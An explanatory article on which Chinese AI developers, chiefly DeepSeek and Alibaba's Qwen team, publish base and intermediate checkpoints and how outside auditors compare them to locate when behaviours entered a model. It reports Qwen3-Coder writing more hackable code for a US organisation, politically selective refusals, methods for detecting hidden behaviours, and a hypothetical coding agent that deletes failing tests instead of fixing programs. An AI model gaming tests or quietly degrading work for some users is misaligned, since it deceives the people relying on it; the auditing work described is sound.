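# Which Chinese AI developers publish base and intermediate checkpoints, and what that lets an outside auditor conclude

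## Training stages, checkpoints and what comparing them can show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, Zhipu and several smaller ones.

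Some Chinese developers publish only the chat model, which is the version users talk to. Others also publish the base model they trained it from, and a few add checkpoints from the middle of training. Anyone who wants to know where a behaviour came from can then compare the finished model with these earlier versions.

### How developers make a language model

The best-documented example of staged training is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. It comes with its training data, code and checkpoints from every stage, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. Chinese developers follow broadly the same order of stages.

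Pre-training comes first and takes longest. The developer starts from random weights, runs the model over a very large body of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. For Olmo 3, this stage ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of its two V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Developers save copies of the weights at intervals. An intermediate checkpoint is any published copy from between the start of training and the final model, other than the base model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists seven checkpoints from Olmo 3's first stage: the untrained weights at step 0, the model after roughly 8.4 billion, 50 billion, 500 billion, 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens, and the model at the end of the stage.

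In mid-training, the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more selective body of text. The term has no agreed definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) tentatively traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition of mid-training as a phase that is shorter than pre-training, longer than fine-tuning, and mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and text written as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual aims as better mathematics, coding and reasoning, and the ability to handle long documents. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle.

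A base model is the checkpoint that a developer publishes as not yet post-trained. Given a question, it may answer or continue the text with more questions. Mid-training usually comes before this point, so the model may already have seen many instructions and answers. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in its mid-training mix. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) examines a 30-billion-parameter model with five pre-training stages, in which instruction data is introduced at the second stage and material resembling the step-by-step records of AI agents at the third. *Qwen 3* (2025), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, calls the question of what counts as a base model "very messy", and an auditor cannot tell from the label alone how a model was trained.

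Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Olmo 3 then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The last step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each step produces a checkpoint, and the last one is the chat model. The Olmo team took 56 days to get from the start of training to the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and post-training took about 9 of them.

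A developer produces an RL-only checkpoint by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Olmo 3 has several, called RL-Zero, trained with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture. The chat model starts from the same base model but is not built from these checkpoints.

A model can also acquire behaviour through distillation, which means training it on the outputs or token probabilities of another model. According to Interconnects, Alibaba put only the two largest "frontier" models of its Qwen3 series through the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and trained the smaller ones largely from the larger. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek uses distillation to combine several models into one. It starts from the base and trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work,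 first by SFT and then by RL. It then trains a unified model to match the experts' token probabilities on text that the unified model generates. A model's lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which the developer trained its weights, may therefore leave out a teacher that supplied some of its behaviour. The chain can also branch, as it did when the Olmo team ran mid-training for its 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel and merged the results.

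### The outside auditor

An outside auditor here means someone, such as a bank's security team or a university group, who has the downloadable files but no access to the developer's training logs, unpublished data or staff. The auditor can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, read its internal state and retrain it, none of which a customer of a closed service can do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the hardest case, in which the auditor receives a finished model and does not know what the hidden behaviour is or what triggers it, "yet must certify it anyway".

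American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to a report by two US House committee chairs, which *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised on 20 November 2026. In the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that companies can rename such a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that its behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

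A month earlier, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the task was an application for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. A company that uses the model would want to know whether the difference arose in pre-training or in Alibaba's post-training, partly because the remedy depends on it. If it arose in post-training, the company could go back to the base model, where one exists, and do its own post-training. If the base model already behaves this way, a version built from it may have the same problem.

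### How a behaviour is tied to a stage

A stage attribution is a claim about when in training a behaviour appeared. To make one, an auditor first establishes which checkpoints belong to one lineage and puts them in chronological order, then tests each for the behaviour using the same prompts and scoring. If the behaviour is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, it entered the model, or became visible, between the two.

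Refusal of political questions makes a convenient example, because a good test for it exists. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in sets that were identical except for the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed chat models refused 86.1% of the requests when they concerned China, 24.0% when they concerned a foreign country and 28.5% when the place was fictional. The comparison with foreign places is what makes the test useful, since a model that is merely cautious would refuse all three at similar rates. (The US-developed models in the study also refused more often when the subject was China, 22.9% against none for the foreign country, so the pattern is not exclusively Chinese, though the gap is far smaller.)

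Suppose that an auditor runs such a test on a chain of four checkpoints and gets these results, which are hypothetical:

| Checkpoint | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from pre-training | 1% | 1% |
| Base model | 3% | 2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 15% |
| Chat model, after reinforcement learning | 85% | 25% |

The gap between the two columns first appears between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, then widens during reinforcement learning. The auditor can therefore conclude that most of the special treatment of China was visible before reinforcement learning, which then strengthened it.

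If the developer published only the base and chat models, the auditor would see the gap grow from 1 point to 60 but could not tell which part of post-training caused it. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any distillation from another model would be equally plausible causes. If the developer published only the chat model, the auditor would have no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. Liu and colleagues had only finished models, ten of them, and they say the refusals could stem from pre-training data, post-training, explicit safety policies or some combination. Their experiments also cannot separate a restriction in the weights from one in the provider's servers, and they count blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. An auditor who runs downloaded weights at least avoids the provider's filter.

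Each additional checkpoint splits one interval of training in two, which helps only if the behaviour arose during that interval. In the hypothetical chain, the pre-training snapshot adds almost nothing because the base model does not yet show the behaviour. If the base model had already refused half the questions about China, the snapshot would have been the most valuable file in the release, and the SFT checkpoint would have been much less useful.

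An auditor can use RL-only checkpoints to test whether reinforcement learning alone can produce the behaviour from that base. If an RL-only checkpoint answers political questions freely while the chat model from the same base refuses them, the auditor has some reason to look at the fine-tuning examples. That reason is fairly weak if the RL-only run rewarded only correct mathematics, because the chat model's reinforcement learning may also have rewarded political caution. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) covers a very full set of branches, with 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at one size: the base, three successive stages each of a reasoning model and an instruction-following model, and six RL-only variants.

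Fine-tuning may reveal a tendency that the base model already had. A base model that only continues text may have little occasion to refuse anything, even if its training data held thousands of refusals or a lot of state media. Comparing checkpoints does not by itself settle the practical question of whether a test can draw out such a tendency, or the statistical question of how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Scoring can also mislead, since an auditor who counts only outright refusals could mistake a change of style between two checkpoints for a change of policy. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese-developed models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, against 2% in English.

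### Outputs, activations and weights

An auditor can compare the outputs, activations and weights of different checkpoints. Outputs are the text each checkpoint produces from the same prompts. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, and they can differ between two checkpoints even when the text is the same. Weights are the model's stored numbers, and the auditor can subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's without running the model.

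Most comparisons are of outputs, and they can trace a behaviour only if the chain ends in a model that shows it. *Not X, but When* (2026) looked for the origin of a Mandarin writing habit, the frequent use of one construction, in 12 checkpoints of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, from families that include DeepSeekMath, Xiaomi's MiMo and InternLM2. Commercial models accessed online used the construction between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, against 0.942 for human writers. Ten of the 12 downloadable checkpoints stayed below 0.5, so there was little of the habit in its conspicuous form to trace.

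Activations can show how a change unfolds within a stage. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares internal features, meaning recurring patterns of activation, across training checkpoints. Many of the features specific to SFT appear early and persist, while features keep changing for longer during reinforcement learning. Haselhorst and colleagues train a reference model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still diverge. They found a clear but modest signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5-7B and a weaker one in DeepSeek-7B. A control comparison of Llama 2's base and chat models showed no such signal. The researchers take this as evidence that the divergence is specific to post-training, but add that comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot show whether anyone installed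 the behaviour deliberately.

Comparing weights is the least direct of the three, because a difference in weights is not enough by itself to predict what the model will do. It can still be informative once researchers know how a particular kind of training changes the weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses weight changes to audit checkpoints for fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the trace it looks for largely persisted when the data, learning rate and length of training changed. Subtracting weights requires two checkpoints of the same architecture, so an outside auditor usually needs a published base model or SFT checkpoint from the same lineage.

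## DeepSeek: base models beside chat models, and R1-Zero

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. From 2023 to the spring of 2026, it published a base model every time it pre-trained a new generation of its main language models. It stopped with V4.1-Flash in September 2026. DeepSeek has also published R1-Zero, the best-known RL-only checkpoint, and intermediate pre-training checkpoints for its first general models only.

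| Release (B = billion parameters) | Date | Base model | RL-only or intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM, 7B and 67B | November 2023, paper January 2024 | Yes, both sizes | Snapshots from pre-training, both sizes |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | February 2024 | Yes | SFT checkpoint |
| V2 and V2-Lite | May 2024 | Yes, both | None |
| V3 | December 2024 | V3-Base | None |
| R1 | January 2025 | Built on V3-Base | R1-Zero (RL-only) |
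| V3-0324 and R1-0528 | March and May 2025 | Built on V3-Base | None |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | V3.1-Base, continued from V3-Base | None |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | V3.2-Exp-Base, continued from V3.1 | None |
| V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | No new base | None |
| V4-Flash and V4-Pro, preview | April 2026 | Yes, both | None |
| V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | No new base | None |
| V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | No new base | None |
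| V4.1-Flash | September 2026, updated October | Not published | None |

DeepSeek pre-trained its first general models, the two DeepSeek LLM base models, on 2 trillion tokens. It stored their intermediate checkpoints in an Amazon S3 bucket, separate from the ordinary download pages, and downloaders pay for the transfer. An auditor can use these checkpoints to find when during pre-training a behaviour emerged in either model. That would be weak evidence about V4-Pro, which has a different architecture and was trained on about sixteen times as many tokens.

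DeepSeek's most complete chain of published checkpoints ends in a small mathematics model. DeepSeek continued training the 7B DeepSeek LLM, mostly on code, to make DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5. It trained that model further on mathematical text to make DeepSeekMath-Base, fine-tuned the result into DeepSeekMath-Instruct, and then applied reinforcement learning to get DeepSeekMath-RL. All five models are downloadable, and each after the first was trained from the one before, so an auditor can trace a change to a single stage of training. DeepSeek has not published such a chain for a flagship model. The V2 paper reports scores for SFT and RL versions of the chat model, but only the RL version is downloadable. V2-Lite is easier to audit because SFT was the only post-training its chat model received.

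DeepSeek has not published every checkpoint an auditor would need. It built Coder-V2, a June 2024 coding model, by training an unpublished intermediate checkpoint of V2 on 6 trillion more tokens. V2 also went on training after that checkpoint, so comparing the published V2 base with Coder-V2 does not isolate the effect of the 6 trillion tokens.

### R1-Zero and R1

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At least five finished models start from it: V3, R1-Zero, R1 and the two updates of spring 2025.

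DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, 16 of them in this case, and a program scores each one. An answer with score $r_i$ then gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it is than the rest of its group:

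$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes the tokens in answers that score above average more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, while limiting how much the model changes in one step. The score rewarded accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running the model's code on tests. Format meant putting the reasoning between the right tags. No person or learned reward model scored the reasoning itself.

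DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's progress with the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems on a single attempt. By the end it solved 71.0% according to the R1 paper of January 2025, or 77.9% according to the version that Nature published that September. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 86.7%.

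R1-Zero was hard to read, however, and it mixed Chinese and English within the same chain of reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this and to make the model useful beyond mathematics and code. The January paper describes four steps:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long worked solutions. Some were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up.
2. It applied GRPO on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
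3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems, barely above R1-Zero.

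Since DeepSeek went back to V3-Base in step 3, R1's weights do not descend from the models made in steps 1 and 2, which contributed only training data. R1-Zero also contributed training data, but less directly, and it was trained separately from the same base as R1. An auditor who treats V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 as successive checkpoints from one training run will draw conclusions that the files cannot support.

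The comparison between V3-Base and R1-Zero is still unusually clean, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from V3-Base using only one kind of training, with simple and known rewards. That training used a short template that tells the model to reason first and then answer. Unless the auditor gives V3-Base the same template, the comparison will measure the effect of the prompt as well as the training.

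With R1 added, the possible results for a given behaviour look like this:

| V3-Base | R1-Zero | R1 | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | The behaviour was there before post-training. |
| Absent | Present | Present | RL on reasoning tasks is enough to bring it out of this base. R1 may still have acquired it from worked examples. |
| Absent | Absent | Present | It comes from something that only R1's pipeline had: the supervised examples, the language reward or the learned reward models. |
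| Absent | Present | Absent | RL alone can produce it, but R1's pipeline prevented or suppressed it. |

In this table "absent" means that the auditor's test did not find the behaviour, which is a weaker claim than it looks for a base model. (Researchers disagree, for instance, about how much V3-Base could already reason before any reinforcement learning.)

The third row is the most likely to mislead, because it is easy to attribute a difference between R1-Zero and R1 to supervised fine-tuning, which only R1 had, when reinforcement learning may have caused it. The Nature version of the paper gives an example, since it includes scores for the unreleased checkpoints between R1's stages. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. After the last round of fine-tuning, the score was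 62.1. The final round of reinforcement learning added the other 25.5 points, more than any other single step after the first fine-tuning. An outsider with only the three public files could not have found this out.

### V3.1 and V3.2-Exp: base models continued from older ones

In August 2025, DeepSeek made V3.1-Base by training V3-Base, an earlier published base model, on roughly 840 billion more tokens. This training had two phases, which extended the length of text the model could handle first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. According to the model card, DeepSeek collected additional long documents for this purpose.

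V3-Base is therefore also an earlier snapshot of V3.1-Base. An auditor who finds a behavior in V3.1 can test for it in both bases and both chat models. If it appears in V3.1-Base but not in V3-Base, it arose during those 840 billion tokens, though the auditor cannot separate the effects of the longer texts from those of the new texts, because DeepSeek added both at once. If the two bases behave alike but the chat models differ, the change came from post-training. Without V3.1-Base, the auditor might attribute a behavior to post-training when it arose in continued pre-training.

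V3.2-Exp extended the chain in September 2025. DeepSeek started from the V3.1 base and trained it on about 945 billion more tokens while switching it to sparse attention, which uses less compute by relating each token to only a selection of the earlier ones. To measure the effect of this change, DeepSeek kept the rest of the training setup in line with that of V3.1-Terminus, its previous chat model. The two chat models are therefore a better controlled pair than most successive releases.

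DeepSeek (2025) lists V3.2-Exp-Base as the parent of V3.2-Exp on the download site Hugging Face. The base model's readme is 47 bytes long and contains only the licence and the name of a software library. DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.2 and the reasoning-heavy V3.2-Speciale on 1 December without releasing a new base model.

The "base model" label on Hugging Face can mislead, because it refers to whatever file another file was made from. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), the page for a compressed copy of V4.1-Flash, lists V4.1-Flash as its base model, although V4.1-Flash is a finished chat model.

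### V4: specialists merged by distillation

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek's download table lists a base and a chat model for each size, all under the permissive MIT licence. Few people download the base models; in May 2026 the *DeepSeek-V4* collection on Hugging Face showed about 11,400 downloads for V4-Pro-Base and 2.97 million for V4-Pro.

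Size is probably part of the reason. At about one byte per parameter, V4-Pro-Base takes up about 1.6 terabytes, which is more than the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Such a server has 1,128 gigabytes, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), a guide to running the later model. V4-Flash-Base fits easily on that server, so it is a sensible place for a university group to start.

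The specialist training outlined in the previous section comes between the base and chat models and again uses GRPO for its reinforcement learning. Programs check the answers where they can. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained grades answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains this grading ability too. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different penalties for length.

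More than ten specialists then serve as teachers for one student. V3.2 had a final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks at this point, and *DeepSeek-V4* replaces it entirely with on-policy distillation, so called because the student learns from text it has written itself. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

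Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the student's next-token probabilities and $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of specialist $i$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's and is zero when they agree. The weight $w_i$ sets how much specialist $i$ counts. DeepSeek computes the distance over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at every position, which gives steadier training than using only the token the student chose.

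DeepSeek published none of the specialists. In May, its V4 collection contained only the two base models and the two chat models. The closest thing to a public specialist is DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), a previous-generation mathematics model built on V3.2-Exp-Base.

Suppose that V4-Flash, working as a coding agent, sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, and that V4-Flash-Base does not when an auditor sets it up to attempt the same task. The behavior could come from the coding specialist's reinforcement learning, if that training rewarded only passing the tests. It could also come from that specialist's fine-tuning examples, or from a different agent specialist through the merge. If the coding specialist were public, the auditor could check whether it behaved this way before the merge. Without it, the auditor can say only that the behavior became visible at some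 point in post-training.

Even an auditor who had every specialist would not have the chat model's ancestors, meaning the earlier checkpoints it was trained from. The specialists were only its teachers, and *DeepSeek-V4*'s description of the merging step does not identify the student's starting weights. The auditor could not fill this gap from the training data either, because DeepSeek's technical documentation for *DeepSeek-V4* describes the data only by broad category: public and licensed text for pre-training, then question-and-answer pairs from the research team, a small portion of which may be based on user input.

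The chat model also has several modes, and the choice of mode can matter more than the difference between two checkpoints. On a February 2026 mathematics contest, V4-Pro solved 31.7% of the problems without reasoning and 95.2% at maximum effort, using the same weights. An auditor who reports a change between the base and chat models therefore has to say which mode the chat model was in.

Different storage formats also complicate direct comparison of the weights. The bases store most numbers in an eight-bit format, while the chat models store their expert weights, which make up the bulk of the model, in a four-bit format that has only 15 distinct values before scaling. Subtracting V4-Flash-Base from V4-Flash therefore gives the effect of post-training plus a lot of rounding error, which could hide a slight change from fine-tuning. Hugging Face lists 292 billion parameters for Flash-Base but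 158 billion for Flash, presumably because it counts each packed pair of four-bit numbers as one.

V4 has one advantage over the R1 family in that it allows the full base-to-chat comparison at two sizes, Flash and Pro, which DeepSeek trained by nearly the same recipe. If a behaviour is absent from the base model but present in the chat model at both sizes, it more likely comes from the recipe than from an accident of one training run. The two comparisons are not independent tests, however, because the models share most of their data and any flaw in it.

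### The updates of summer 2026, and a base that DeepSeek kept

DeepSeek replaced both V4 previews over the summer. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the first update, V4-Flash-0731, keeps the April architecture and improved mostly through a new round of fine-tuning, and that DeepSeek did not explain how this round differed from the old one. DeepSeek calls the model the official version that supersedes the preview, in a description reproduced by the model-hosting company FriendliAI in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). FriendliAI also reproduces DeepSeek's description of V4-Pro-0813, which uses similar words and says that DeepSeek built the model on the preview's structure.

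Neither update came with a new base model, and there is decent evidence that DeepSeek was not using a newer, unreleased one as its reference. Comparison tables it published in September again included V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base, and both models had exactly the same scores as in April on all 13 benchmarks with unchanged settings. DeepSeek could still have done some further next-token training before the summer fine-tuning. "The same structure" describes the architecture, and two models can share an architecture without sharing any weights.

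The model's behaviour changed greatly between the April preview and the July version. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Flash went from 7.3% to 54.4% and Pro from 12.8% to 62.7%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws, Flash went from 38.7% to 76.7%. An auditor who had approved the preview for use inside a company could not have applied that approval to the July version.

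An auditor can still use the April base to study the new versions by testing V4-Flash-Base, the preview and V4-Flash-0731 with the same prompts. How to interpret the results depends on whether DeepSeek made the July model from the preview or from the base, which it has not disclosed. If it trained the preview further, a difference between the two chat models comes from the new round of fine-tuning. If it went back to the base, as it did halfway through making R1, the difference reflects two separate runs of post-training. The summer files also include an add-on that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead, which accounts for about 20 billion extra parameters in Flash. A comparison of weights should leave out the add-on because it has no counterpart in the April base.

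Even this much is impossible with V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's announcement of 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026) links to the finished model and to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), but not to a base model. The base certainly exists, because the model card that AMAImedia copied gives its scores on 20 benchmarks. V4-Flash-Base is not a substitute, because DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch, on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, with a new architecture and 552 billion parameters in its main part.

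An outside auditor of V4.1-Flash has two finished checkpoints, the September original and an update of 17 October. vLLM describes the update as changing only the weights, with the same architecture, tokenizer and prompt format, so the two are easy to compare. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the series carries the MIT licence, so an auditor is free to modify and retrain both checkpoints. But a trait that appears in both could have come from any stage of training.

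DeepSeek also announced in September that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. It therefore no longer offers customers the largest model for which it has published a base, though companies that downloaded V4-Pro can still run it.

DeepSeek has given no reason for holding back the V4.1 base, but it has since set conditions for future releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports a policy dated December that sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks. DeepSeek can release models that fall below the strongest open-weight reference. Models that match or exceed it need further analysis and approval, and DeepSeek will not publish the weights of top-tier models without documented evidence of a safety margin. The company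 must test candidates without its online service's safeguards, since people who download a model will run it without them.

It is not obvious whether a base model would pass such a test more easily than the chat model made from it. The base model has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but it is also much worse at carrying out the long tasks that make a model dangerous.

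## Alibaba's Qwen: base models for some sizes only

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, releases its Qwen models in many more sizes than DeepSeek, from less than a billion parameters to 2.4 trillion. Whether an auditor can get a base model depends on the model's size and release year. For Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Alibaba published base models up to 72 billion parameters, the largest open size. For Qwen3 (April 2025), it withheld the base models for the two largest sizes. The Qwen3.5 series of early 2026 goes up to 397 billion parameters, but its largest confirmed base model has 35 billion. Alibaba does not appear to have published a base model for any Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 or Qwen4 release.

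Many Qwen model names give two parameter counts. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. It is a mixture of experts, so much of the network consists of small parallel parts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. A name with one parameter count, such as Qwen3-32B, belongs to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

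| Release | Size | Base model published? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Yes | April 2025 |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B | Yes | May 2025 |
| | 32B | No | Early 2026 |
| | 235B-A22B | No | May 2025 |
| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 80B-A3B | No | March 2026 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, February 2026 | 80B-A3B | Yes | 2026 |
| Qwen3.5, February and March 2026 | 0.8B | Unconfirmed | – |
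| | 2B | Yes | 22 August 2026 |
| | 4B | Yes | 2026 |
| | 9B | Yes | 23 August 2026 |
| | 27B | No | 17 August 2026 |
| | 35B-A3B | Yes | 6 March 2026 |
| | 122B-A10B | Unconfirmed | – |
| | 397B-A17B | Apparently not | December 2026 |
| Qwen3.6, April 2026 | 27B | Unconfirmed | – |
| | 35B-A3B | Apparently not | 22 April 2026 |
| Qwen3.8, August 2026 | 27B | No | 17 August 2026 |
| | 2.4T-A95B | Apparently not | August 2026 |
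| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026 | 125B-A6B | Apparently not | August 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 2.4T | No weights at all | 16 November 2026 |
| Qwen4, December 2026 | 35B-A3B | Apparently not | 4 December 2026 |

"No" means that people looked for the base model and could not find it. "Apparently not" is weaker and means that people have found only a post-trained model. Qwen's release list on GitHub can't be used to check whether the unconfirmed sizes have base models, because it omits all base models, including ones that exist.

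### Where the base models stop

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in three batches: the 397B flagship on 16 February 2026, three mid-sized models on 24 February and four small ones on 2 March. The largest confirmed base model in the series is the one for the mid-sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has less than a tenth of the flagship's parameters. aimodels44 (2026) described this base model in early March in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, and the hosting company DeepInfra lists it as the parent on its page for the finished model, also titled *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*. For the flagship, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, records only a post-trained checkpoint.

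Alibaba published a base for Qwen3-30B-A3B but not for Qwen3-32B, and for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but not for Qwen3.5-27B, so parameter count alone does not determine which models get one. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B are the largest dense models of their generations. Users can lose track of which bases exist. In August 2026, one asked on Qwen's discussion page for the base of Qwen3.8-27B, and another replied that it was Qwen3.5-27B-Base. Asked where to download that, the second user admitted assuming that Alibaba had published it, as it had for the 9B model.

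These dense models matter because many people run them. Interconnects noted in 2025 that models with around 32 billion parameters were very popular, and in about September 2026 a user's post on Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B called it the most-liked model on Hugging Face. The published base of a mixture-of-experts model is a poor substitute for a dense model's own base, even when the total size is similar. The two models come from separate training runs, and their architectures differ, so an auditor cannot subtract one set of weights from the other.

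Part of the explanation for Qwen3.8 is that Alibaba did not release the small sizes. Three of the four confirmed Qwen3.5 bases have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3.8 came as a 27B model, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and the experimental Flash-Next, and users were still asking for a 9B version in November. But the missing small sizes cannot explain the 35B-A3B models of Qwen3.6 and Qwen4, since Alibaba published a base of that nominal size for Qwen3.5.

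An auditor of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B might still be able to use the older Qwen3.5 base. Qwen (2026) names no parent in the model's metadata and says Qwen3.6 builds on Qwen3.5's breakthroughs, which could refer to the design or to the weights. If the two architectures match, the auditor can measure how far apart the weights are. Post-training usually changes weights only a little, so a model stays much closer to its own base than to a model pre-trained separately. If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is about as close to the Qwen3.5 base as the Qwen3.5 chat model is, the auditor would have good grounds for treating that base as an ancestor of both.

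This will not work for Qwen4-35B-A3B, despite the similar name. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), the model combines two memory-saving forms of attention and adds n-gram embeddings, stored numbers that the model looks up for short sequences of tokens. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) puts these embeddings at about 20.5 billion parameters, on top of the 35 billion in the name. The Qwen3.5 base could at most be a rough guide to the effects of Alibaba's older training data.

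### The Qwen3 base models that Alibaba kept

Qwen3 was the first Qwen generation in which Alibaba withheld the base models for some sizes. Interconnects initially reported that Alibaba had released base versions of the models, then added a correction on 4 May 2025 that the two largest base models were missing, and called their absence surprising.

Alibaba had certainly trained both Qwen3-235B-A22B-Base and Qwen3-32B-Base. In its announcement, it gave benchmark results for the first and stated that the second performed as well as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a model with more than twice as many parameters. Outsiders could not check that comparison because they could download only the older model.

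On Qwen's page for the 235B model, a user asked for both bases so that others could reproduce the benchmark results, study how performance changes with size, and fine-tune the models for work far from mathematics and code, such as novels. The only reply was "Patience, young Padawan", a Star Wars joke from a user whose affiliation is unclear. Users asked for the 32B base more persistently. By early 2026, Hugging Face listed six discussions requesting it, the first from the week of the release and the latest from around the end of 2025.

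Alibaba does not appear to have given a reason. Commercial caution is not a very satisfying explanation. A strong base model is a good starting point for a competitor's product, but competitors can also build on the finished models, which Alibaba released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The same thing happened with Qwen3-Next in September 2025. Qwen stated on the model card that Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Base outperformed Qwen3-32B-Base at 10% of the training cost. Alibaba had published neither model, so outsiders could not check the comparison. A user quoted the claim in *No base model*, the discussion ricardo-rei had opened, and reported searching the collection for the new base model without finding it.

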